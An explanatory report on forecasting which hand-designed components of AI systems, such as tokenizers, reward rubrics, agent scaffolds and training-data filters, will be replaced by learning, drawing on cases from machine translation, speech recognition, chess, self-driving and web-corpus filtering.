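# Forecasting which hand-designed components of current AI systems will be learned next

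## What is a hand-designed component, and what does it mean for it to be learned?

An AI system in 2026 consists of a trained model and many hand-designed components. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. The hand-designed components include the procedure that cuts text into units the network can read, the rules that score its answers during training, the instructions that precede every request, and the code that runs commands the model outputs. In chess, speech recognition and computer vision, learning or large-scale search replaced methods that experts had built by hand. The same may happen to some components of today's systems. Forecasting which ones, and when, depends on what counts as a component and what counts as learned.

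A component is a separable part of an AI system, or of the process that trains it, with an identifiable job such as splitting text or scoring answers. It is hand-designed when people specify it explicitly in code, rules or text. It is learned when optimization against data or feedback determines it, as with a model's weights. Most components are partly hand-designed and partly learned.

### One request through an agent

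An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files or running programs, as well as reply. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The harness, also called the agent scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and checks that let the model act.

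One of the eleven is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt from an instruction file for the particular model, a list of tools with a description and parameter format for each, and a message about which folders it may write to and when it must ask before running a command. It then adds the user's standing instructions and the name of the current folder, and puts the request last. People wrote nearly all of this text or the templates that produce it.

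A tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into the units a language model reads and writes, then converts the prompt into integers called tokens. The model uses its weights to generate new tokens one at a time. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print the README. If it is a tool call, ordinary code runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead.

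Long jobs can exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Codex therefore compacts the conversation, replacing the history with something shorter that the model produces. In an early version, the user had to type a command to start this, and the model wrote a summary following written instructions. Codex now compacts automatically when the token count passes a threshold that people set, and OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

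*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a similar loop in six phases, only one of which is the model call. But counting phases understates the model's role, because its output selects the tool and ends the loop. Counting lines of code is also misleading. Barbaste and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent, a research agent, fits every basic part of a scaffold into roughly 100 lines, while Codex has about 1.1 million. The reported scores for mini-SWE-agent on real software issues are in the same range as those of much larger systems, although the models differ. Most of the extra code in the commercial products is for safety, user experience and extensions.

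Those safety parts differ in how strictly they constrain the model. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, treats an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. A model can fail to follow an instruction, but a working sandbox stops it from writing outside the sandbox regardless of how it was trained.

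### How training sets the weights, and what it leaves alone

The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, a program feeds the network text and checks how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Low probability on the true token means a high loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to move all the weights at once, in the simplest case by

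$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a step size that people choose. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is most of what "training" means.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and doesn't give the model a correct text to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. In both procedures, the update changes only the weights. It doesn't change the tokenizer, the scoring rule, the learning rate or the code of the agent loop unless someone builds a way for it to do so.

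*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights, in effect), shows how much of such a system is not learned. The company's engineers filtered templated and machine-generated pages out of the web data. They kept the previous generation's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and added a few tokens. They set the number of layers at 61. Most of the weights in these layers are in "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. A learned router picks the experts in all but the first three layers, where a fixed hash function of the token's number picks them. The engineers used an optimizer called Muon for most weights and an older one, AdamW, for the rest, with a learning rate that climbs over the first 2,000 steps, holds, and then falls to a tenth of its peak. When training became unstable,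 they clamped certain internal values to between −10 and 10. This worked, though they write that a full theoretical explanation is still missing.

The reward was also a mixture. Fixed checkers and test cases scored tasks with easily verified answers. For other tasks, people curated data with rubrics (lists of written criteria for a judge), and the model itself did the judging.

The table sets out the main components and how people and training currently divide each one.

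| Component | Its job | What people fix | What training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Selects training text | Topics, quality tiers, cut-offs | Classifiers that score pages |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens | Procedure, vocabulary size | Nothing, once model training starts |
| Architecture | Lays out the network | Type, number and size of layers | Weights, including most expert routing |
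| Optimizer | Turns gradients into weight changes | Update formula, learning-rate schedule | Usually nothing |
| Reward function and rubrics | Score behaviour | Checkers, criteria | Judge models |
| Agent scaffold | Lets the model act | Loop, tools, instructions | Choice of tool, when to stop |
| Retrieval and memory | Bring information into the prompt | Search tools, storage, thresholds | Search queries, summaries |
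| Safety filters and permissions | Block or allow content and actions | Policies, sandbox | Reviewer models |
| Behavioural specification | Describes how a model should behave | The text | How closely the model follows it |

### Five outcomes that share one word

Engineers and commentators use "learned" for at least five different things that can happen to a component, so a prediction can be right about one and wrong about another.

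The mildest form of learning is tuning, in which experiments set a component's numbers but leave its form unchanged. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains sized a coding model to run about as fast as an existing one on a single graphics processor. With 64 experts per layer, activating two for each token cut latency by a factor of about 1.5 compared with activating eight, but quality suffered, so JetBrains settled on eight. Data informed that number, but people chose the grid of settings, the benchmarks and the use of experts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) follows a common shortcut in its experiments, using sweeps on small models to find good settings and a scaling rule to carry them over to bigger ones.

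Design search goes further than tuning because it can change the form of a component. A program tries variants of a prompt, a tool or a piece of code, often proposed by a language model, and keeps those that score better. The result is still code or text that a person can read. The border with tuning is sometimes blurry, since the number of layers could count as a setting or as part of the design, but a search that can add a new tool to an agent does more than adjust a number.

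In other cases a separately trained model replaces the hand-written part. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a small classifier that gives every web page a quality score, a job that hand-written rules could also do. The score is learned, but the model's designers created the sorting scheme around it by hand, dividing pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers (480 buckets) so that they could control the mix of training data.

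Joint training removes the separation between the component and the main model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped the usual stand-alone reward model and applied reinforcement learning to the main model's judging as well as its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations. But the same weights now produce both the answers and the grades, so a blind spot in the answers may well recur in the grading. A separately trained judge at least stays fixed while the main model changes.

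In the strongest outcome, absorption, the model's weights take over a component's job and engineers delete the component. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code, which is still an instruction but leaves more to the model. Anthropic also moved some of the removed text, the guidance on code review and verification, into separate files that the agent loads when needed, so the 80% is an upper limit on what the weights absorbed.

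The main model can also take over the work of a separate trained part. Chatbots commonly use a small extra model to decide whether a question needs a web search, or to write search queries. DeepSeek trained its main model to do these jobs when a special marker follows the input. This reuses computation the main model has already done and meant DeepSeek no longer had to maintain the small model, though DeepSeek still chose which jobs the main model would learn.

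### Why an AI-written rule is still a rule

Design search is the outcome people most easily mistake for absorption, because in both cases no person writes the rule. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a scaffold with eight kinds of editable component. Each component is a file, so a diff can show, line by line, what an edit changed. One file holds guardrails that are included in every model call.

Suppose that file contains the line "Ask before deleting any file". A language model reads a week of logs, finds that users always approve deletions in a temporary folder, and changes the line to "Ask before deleting any file outside the temporary folder". Although no person wrote the new version, anyone can read it, dispute it or restore the old one. The agent's weights are unchanged, so removing the line removes the instruction.

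Now suppose that engineers instead train the agent on thousands of episodes, with a penalty for each unwelcome deletion. The agent might behave identically in ordinary use, but there would be no written rule for the engineers to inspect or remove. They would have to test the agent to find out which deletions it avoids. Whether a rule is written down or learned in training is a separate question from who writes it, so even if AI writes most scaffolds, there could be more scaffold code than ever.

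### The bitter lesson

Much of the expectation that learning will keep outperforming hand design goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. His main conclusion from 70 years of AI research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computer they have now, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But he argued that massively more computation becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical research project.

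In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton describes a historical pattern in AI research. Researchers build their knowledge into systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. In the long run, this approach plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

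People often cite the essay for claims it doesn't make. It gives no dates for future changes. The remark about research projects comes closest to a timescale, but Sutton's own examples took longer. Go followed chess by some 20 years, and the change in language processing took decades. He also doesn't rank components or offer a way to tell which will be learned next. His claim is about search as much as learning, and he notes that learning played little part in the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He doesn't predict the end of human design either. He says modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution, a structure that people chose, and he wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", which people would still have to design.

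It is not clear that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that a game supplies its own information, while a language model continually needs facts and rare linguistic patterns from people. That seems right about data, but it gives little reason to expect a hand-built tokenizer or control loop to last. Sutton himself has called large-scale pre-training and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, and in a lecture covered by The Tech (2026), he argued for agents that learn continually from experience after deployment. Someone could accept all of his 2019 essay and still not know whether tokenizers will outlast reward rubrics.

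### What a checkable forecast contains

A usable forecast specifies a component, one of the five outcomes, a date and a test that someone else could carry out. Adding a probability makes it possible to score the forecaster afterwards. The forecast "Scaffolds will disappear as models improve" cannot be proven wrong, because it doesn't specify a component, an outcome or a year.

The model-specific instruction files in Codex are a convenient example because OpenAI keeps them in a public code repository. One could forecast, with a probability of, say, 30%, that by the end of 2027 the model will have learned the contents of these files and the repository will have no such file for OpenAI's newest coding model. Anyone could check whether the repository has one.

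Looking for the file would not be enough, because instructions can move elsewhere without being learned. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents three months apart and found policy on behaviour moving out of prompt text and into configuration. In Codex, OpenAI's server also controls a separate system message, so instructions could move to a place where outsiders cannot read them. A better test would also compare the same model's scores with and without the instructions, using the same tasks and amount of computation, and fix in advance how large a drop would count as a loss. The choice of tasks matters as much as the margin. Anthropic's deletions caused no measurable drop in scores on coding evaluations, but a line about when to ask permission could prevent an agent from deleting a folder even if it did not improve a coding score.

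## What predicts that learning will soon replace a component?

The 30% in the forecast about Codex's instruction files was a placeholder. To improve on it, a forecaster needs to know which currently observable properties of a component make its replacement more or less likely. Eight are plausible candidates. The mechanisms behind them are fairly clear, but the statistical evidence is thin.

### Eight candidate predictors

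The most obvious predictor is a trustworthy measure of success that is easy to apply. Optimization compares many attempts, so it is impractical if a person needs an hour to score each one. A measure that is easy to apply but wrong is worse, because optimization will raise the score without making the component do its job better.

Learning a component also requires a way to work out how changing it would affect the final result. Inside a neural network, the gradient provides this. Outside the network, engineers can try variants of the component and score the whole system each time, but this is slow, and the effect on the score is hard to detect when the component influences one decision among hundreds.

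Learning also needs enough data to replace a component, because the learned version must get from examples what people would otherwise build in. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared a neural translation system with an older statistical one, built from separate parts, after training both on amounts of English–Spanish text ranging from 0.4 million to 386 million words. On the smallest set, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the older system scored 16.4. The neural system overtook the older one at about 15 million words and led by 31.1 to 28.4 on the full set. A forecaster who had tested only small datasets would have wrongly dismissed the neural approach.

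Learning is more likely to replace a component that runs often, because the one-time cost of training is spread over more uses. Another sign is a shrinking gap between the learned and hand-designed versions in compute-matched comparisons, which give both the same amount of computation. If the learned version loses by less every year, a forecaster can extrapolate to estimate when it will overtake the hand-designed one. When computation isn't matched, a better score may only reflect a bigger compute budget.

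Some components only compensate for a model's weakness and become unnecessary when the model improves. Schmid, in *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, gives examples from agent scaffolds. The agent company Manus rebuilt its scaffold five times in six months, and Vercel, a web-hosting company, removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster responses. These are anecdotes, and a rebuilt scaffold is still hand-designed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, come closer to measuring this effect. They studied frameworks in which a language model writes quick rules for hard routing and scheduling problems. They scored each framework on its amount of hand-built structure, ran it with ten language models of different strength, and fitted a line to the results. Frameworks with less structure gained more from stronger models. Zhu and colleagues designed both the structure score and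 the framework that performed best, so an independent replication would be useful.

Learning is also more likely to replace a component soon if few outside systems depend on its format, because engineers can then swap it without asking many others to change. The last predictor is whether the component's failures are tolerable. If they are, engineers can release a learned version while it still makes odd mistakes, then use those mistakes to improve it.

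### The break-even condition

Several of these properties fit into one inequality. Replacing a component pays off when

$$N(g - m) > F$$

where N is the number of uses before the learned version goes stale, g is the gain per use, m is the extra running cost per use and F is the one-off cost of building it.

Suppose a hypothetical learned component costs $2 million to build, gains $0.004 per use and costs an extra $0.001 per use to run. It nets $0.003 per use, so it needs about 667 million uses to pay for itself. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports that Google Translate was handling about 18 million Chinese-to-English translations a day in September 2016. At that rate, the component would pay for itself in about 37 days, while a company with 10,000 uses a day would need more than 180 years.

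How soon a component becomes obsolete can matter as much as how often it is used. If a new main model makes the component obsolete after six months, it needs about 3.7 million uses a day to break even. The developer of a widely used model can spread F over all its customers, which is a reason to expect parts that every user shares to become learned before parts that encode one company's rules. Sutton's argument applies here because cheaper computation lowers both F and m.

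The condition uses the average gain, which can hide rare disasters. If the invented component caused $50,000 of damage once in 10 million uses, the expected damage would be $0.005 per use. That is more than the whole gain, so no number of uses would make the component worthwhile. In practice, g is the hardest quantity to estimate, because someone has to put a price on a slightly better translation or answer.

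### Google's switch to neural translation

Google's translation service is the best-documented past case. Its old system used many separate components to split a sentence into words and phrases and translate them largely independently. A single neural network that read the whole sentence replaced it. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) and *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017), both accounts from inside the project, give enough detail to score all eight predictors as of September 2015, when the project began.

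| Predictor | Situation around September 2015 | Favoured a switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | BLEU was instant but rough; human ratings were better but slow | Mostly |
| Path for credit | Gradients ran through the whole network | Yes |
| Data | Google had 100 to 1,000 times more text than public sets, the largest of which had 36 million sentence pairs | Yes |
| Number of uses | Millions a day for one language pair | Yes |
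| Gap at equal compute | About level on modest public tests, but usually worse on very large datasets and much slower | No |
| Compensates for a model's weakness | The old system was the translator, with no other model to compensate for | Does not apply |
| Outside dependence | Text in and text out, as before | Yes |
| Tolerable failures | Users already put up with clumsy translations | Yes |

The predictors correctly indicated the outcome. Google switched all Chinese-to-English traffic to neural translation in September 2016 and had launched it for 97 languages by August 2017. But most of the favourable entries had been true for much of the service's ten-year life. Google had the users, text, rough measure and simple interface long before it had a good neural translator, so these entries made translation a good candidate but didn't indicate the year of the switch.

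The gap at equal compute was the only predictor that could have given a date, and in September 2015 it suggested a long wait. Better algorithms and Google's own AI chips then cut the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months, by Schuster's account. Google had expected to launch in three years but took 13.5 months. If people with access to all the internal results overestimated by a factor of nearly three, outsiders should put wide margins on their dates.

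The case also shows that an automatic measure can be trusted to detect a large improvement, but not always a small one. Wu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score 500 translations from 0 to 6. The older type of system got 37.0 on BLEU, the automatic measure, and 3.87 from the raters, while a group of neural models got 40.35 and 4.46. Google then used reinforcement learning to optimize more directly for BLEU. The BLEU score rose to 41.16, but the raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this step out of its tests on production data.

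Early neural translators tended to drop words, so the new system's engineers wrote a formula by hand that favoured longer translations covering the whole source sentence. It raised BLEU by 1.1 points. After reinforcement learning, the same formula added only 0.2 points, since the model had learned to cover the sentence without it. This is what one would expect of a part that compensates for a model's weakness. But Google dropped the reinforcement learning and kept the formula. Training could have taken over the formula's job, but Google had no other reason to do that training.

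### Speech, images, chess and driving

Learning replaced the hand-designed speech recognition pipeline in stages. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes the conventional design: an acoustic model that maps sound to speech units, a pronunciation dictionary that maps those units to words, and a language model that judges which word sequences are likely. Engineers trained the models separately and curated the dictionary by hand, so errors in the final transcript did not directly correct any of them. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), neural networks first replaced a statistical part inside the acoustic model, and only later did one jointly trained network replace the pipeline. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) report in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* that deep learning cut word errors by more than 50% over a decade. Word error rate had been easy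 to compute and fairly trustworthy throughout, and the single network made it possible to use errors in the final transcript to correct every part.

Learning replaced hand-designed image features, the patterns that vision programs look for, more quickly. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network that learned its own features beat systems with hand-designed ones by a wide margin. The contest supplied over a million labelled photographs and a fixed error measure, and misclassifying a photograph harmed nobody.

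Stockfish, a leading chess program, comes closest to a controlled experiment. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. For years it calculated those scores from chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned through automated test games. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to score positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so they used close to the same amount of compute even though the network was slower. Lichess, a chess website, found that Stockfish could examine about 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it took to examine 4 million without it.

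The test games had been available for years and had mostly helped people tune the handwritten version, so a good measure also helps hand design. The new element was a type of network, first used in the Japanese game shogi, that updates only the parts affected by a move, so it runs quickly on ordinary processors. Even after such a clear win, Stockfish kept the handwritten evaluation until 2024. Whether a forecast of "replacement" came true in 2020 or 2024 therefore depends on whether it meant better performance or deleted code.

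Driving software is a mixed case. At a demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 11 of its driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". According to Fortune (2025), Tesla completed the switch in September 2024, having switched city driving some months earlier. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, also trains its driving model end to end. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that also produces explicit lists of objects and road elements, which other software can use for safety checks. Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer, which the company calls non-negotiable, that monitors every path the driving model proposes.

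Data and credit favour learning as much in driving as in translation, but the risk of failure holds it back in driving. A Waymo vice president told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a car has no refresh button after a mistake. Serious crashes are also rare, so engineers need an enormous number of miles to tell whether a change has reduced them. Waymo's engineers have kept a hand-designed separation between the part that drives and the part that checks, though the checking part is itself AI-based. It is hard to say whether this makes the cars safer than Tesla's. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Waymo's total at over 200 million miles, but Waymo started much earlier, and Tesla has not made clear whether its own figure includes supervised driving.

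### Verifiability as the main predictor

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran computer vision at Tesla, made the best-known general forecast of this kind. In a 2017 essay, he used "Software 2.0" to mean programs produced by optimization, usually as the weights of a neural network. In a talk abstract included in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, he describes a lot of existing code as already in transition, with developers moving from writing explicit algorithms to curating datasets.

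Tesla's own software moved from hand-written code to learned weights, but most other software did not. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, objects that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run as ordinary code, and that the real change has been in who writes it. Language models now write a lot of human-readable code, which is closer to design search than to replacing code with weights.

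In November 2025 Karpathy named verifiability as the most predictive feature of a task, in a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted. He required that a system be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. This partly described what had already happened, since he wrote a month later that training on automatically checked rewards had become a major new stage of model development during 2025.

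Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a similar rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), arguing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Wei lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five.

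The word "solvable" makes this rule hard to refute, because a defender could say that any problem AI has not solved was not solvable. Wei's main evidence also has a selection problem. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular ones meet his first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark failing those conditions would have trouble becoming popular. Benchmarks therefore contain few of the hard-to-check tasks on which the rule could fail.

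Translation doesn't fit the rule well. A sentence has no single right translation, and even translations by people fluent in both languages averaged only about 5 out of 6 in Google's tests. Learning still replaced hand-designed components, because millions of existing translations gave the network an example to imitate at every word. Plentiful examples can therefore make up for the lack of a good way to check outputs. This matters for components such as retrieval or memory, where decisions are hard to score but records of good ones may exist.

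Both men were also writing about tasks rather than components. Being able to check whether an agent fixed a bug doesn't show whether its search tool, instructions or memory was responsible. Nor does verifiability determine which of the five outcomes will follow. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well. That kind of search can produce readable code without producing any new weights. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* raises a more basic worry, that building the checker may be harder than training the model. Its example is an AI-written biography with subtle errors that only the person described could spot.

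### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

Five past cases are not many for testing eight predictors, and people remember these five because learning took over at least part of the job in each. The list of predictors is also based largely on these cases, so we should expect it to fit them fairly well.

Looking only at past successes doesn't show how often the components that nobody replaced had the same properties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of components become learned in a given period and that 90% of those had an easily computed measure of success. If 60% of the surviving hand-designed components also had one, then finding such a measure should raise the forecast only from 10% to about 14%. If just 15% of the survivors had one, it should raise the forecast to 40%. The data on past successes would be the same in both cases. Hand-designed optimizers, for example, are still in general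 use even though training loss is an excellent measure of success for learned ones.

Records of successes can also hide failures. Wu and colleagues mention a 1991 attempt at end-to-end neural translation that had limited success, and later neural methods that were less accurate than the standard systems. Counting translation as a single success in 2016 leaves out 25 years in which a bet on neural networks would usually have lost. It also hides differences between languages and subjects. When Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 on BLEU and the older one 10.2. In 2017, whether neural systems translated better still depended on the text.

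A fairer sample would start from system descriptions published in some past year, say 2010, and list every component before looking up what happened to it. It would include components that nobody tried to replace and those where an attempt failed. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes would score the predictors, using only documents from that year. For each component, the sample would record when a learned version first performed better, when it went into use and when engineers deleted the old one. Components that are still hand-designed would stay in the sample, marked as not yet replaced.

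Companies rarely publish the replacements they abandoned, so even this sample would miss many failures. Open projects are a better place to find them. For example, Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a public site that records the patches that failed as well as those that passed.

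## How far have learned models replaced hand-written rules for choosing training data?

Learned models have so far replaced only some of the hand-written rules for filtering training text. Small trained classifiers now make many of the finer judgements about which web pages are worth training on, but simple rules still remove more text, at least in the most detailed recent account of a pipeline. Open projects have published many of the filter variants they rejected as well as the ones they chose.

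### From web crawl to corpus

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, turned 96 snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Software first extracted the main text of each page, dropping menus and other boilerplate. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites, a small classifier kept English pages, and rules about length and repetition removed junk, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

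Many of the rules came from two older corpora. Google built C4 from a single web snapshot from April 2019. Its rules dropped lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in punctuation. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, and pages that contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket. The curly bracket rule also excluded a lot of program code. MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, had rules on word counts, common words and repetition. One of them dropped a page if duplicated lines made up at least 20% of its characters.

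Rules like these help. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. C4's punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a test of picking a sensible continuation, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that removed less, they compared more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse set of pages. One of the rules they found drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. Together with two similar rules, it raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

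### What C4's word list removed

C4 also excluded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which had been compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. Its counts imply that the list removed about 8% of pages but 21% of tokens, probably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

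Dodge and colleagues sampled pages that C4's word list had removed and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The true gap could be smaller, because the researchers inferred dialect with a model trained on tweets, which may itself associate swearing with certain dialects. They recommended against using word lists to filter web corpora, and FineWeb left out C4's list when it borrowed C4's other rules.

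### Training a classifier to judge pages

A large language model can judge a page by its content, but running one on billions of pages would cost too much, so developers usually train a smaller model to predict its ratings. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a subset of its FineWeb dataset, this way. It had Llama 3, Meta's open model, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on those ratings. Scoring all of FineWeb with the classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Hugging Face kept the pages that scored 3 or higher, which contained 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

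Penedo and colleagues then trained the same 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each version. With the filtered text, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons systematic by fixing the model and training recipe so that only the data could vary. Its main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. At 1.4 billion parameters, a model trained on data filtered by rules alone scored 27.5. Adding fastText, a simple text classifier, raised this to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, and a classifier that used a more sophisticated representation of the text gave 27.2, slightly worse than rules alone.

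The examples used to train the classifier mattered more than its sophistication. The best fastText classifier learned to tell ordinary web pages from a mix of chatbot-style instructions and popular answers on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the data it selected scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia as its examples of good text and 36.9 for RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered by rules. The importance of choosing the right examples may explain why rules lasted as long as they did. OpenAI had already used a classifier for GPT-3 in 2020, but when Li and colleagues approximated its choice of good examples, they got only 37.5.

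They also found that tests on small models could identify good filters with much less computation. Across ten methods, results at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and a small run took 26 processor-hours instead of 3,700.

DCLM's filter kept only the top 10% of pages, which is a problem for developers who need many trillions of tokens. Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) found in *Nemotron-CC* that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers agreed on just 10% of the pages that either one selected. They therefore scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score. They sorted the pages into 20 bands, tested how further training on each band affected a partly trained model, and grouped the bands into five quality levels based on the results.

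The same team found that the older rules removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. The team switched the rules off for those pages and kept them for the rest. MMLU rose from 54.1 to 57.5, although the average on other tasks fell from 60.9 to 60.6. The finished corpus matched DCLM on MMLU and contained four times as many unique tokens from real pages.

### Training the selection rule on its effect

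A page that looks like a good example may not teach a model anything, so researchers have tried to select data by its effect on the model. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) is a partial step toward this. It measured how well six Llama models of known ability predicted each page, then trained a classifier to find pages that the stronger models predicted better.

Data-mixture optimization sets how much of the training data comes from each source. People can do this by trial and error, as in *SmolLM2* (2025), which settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM after testing several ratios. *MergeMix* (2026) surveys automated methods, including RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to predict which mixture will work best. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) avoids most of those runs by merging the weights of trained models in different proportions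 and using each merged model as a proxy for one trained on the corresponding mixture. People still choose the sources and the tests, so these methods are closer to tuning than to replacing the filter.

DataRater, from Google DeepMind, goes down to individual texts. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a small network to give each text in a batch a weight. A language model takes a training step in which highly weighted texts count for more, and is then tested on held-out text. In the simplest case of one plain gradient step,

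$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta')\cdot\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

where wᵢ is the weight of text i, ℓᵢ is the loss on that text and L is the loss on the held-out text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the text also lowers the held-out loss, so its weight should go up. Training passes this signal back to the rating network, and the result is a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through the learning process itself. The real system goes through two training steps at a time and uses eight language models of 400 million parameters.

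For models with 1 billion parameters, DataRater saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match training on the original data. This figure includes the compute used to score the texts but not to train DataRater, which took 58.4% as much compute as one such run. At the maximum saving, DataRater would recover that compute by the second run. But the large savings came from loosely filtered data. On C4, which had already been cleaned with hand-written rules, the average gain was minor and some scores fell. Calian and colleagues also compared DataRater only against training without further filtering, so their results don't show that it beats a good classifier, which most developers would otherwise use.

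### What open developers do in 2025 and 2026

Recent open-model reports mostly describe using rules and classifiers together. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, keeps rules as the base and adds two kinds of classifier. *EngGPT2* (2026) takes ready-made text from FineWeb-Edu and a similar mathematics corpus. *MiniCPM4* (2025) repeatedly retrains its classifier on pages that the previous version sorted.

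Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives token counts for every stage of filtering. The company started with 111 trillion tokens, not counting non-English pages. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, hand-written rules reduced that to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion. The rules removed over three times as many tokens as the classifiers, though they also came first and handled the easier cases.

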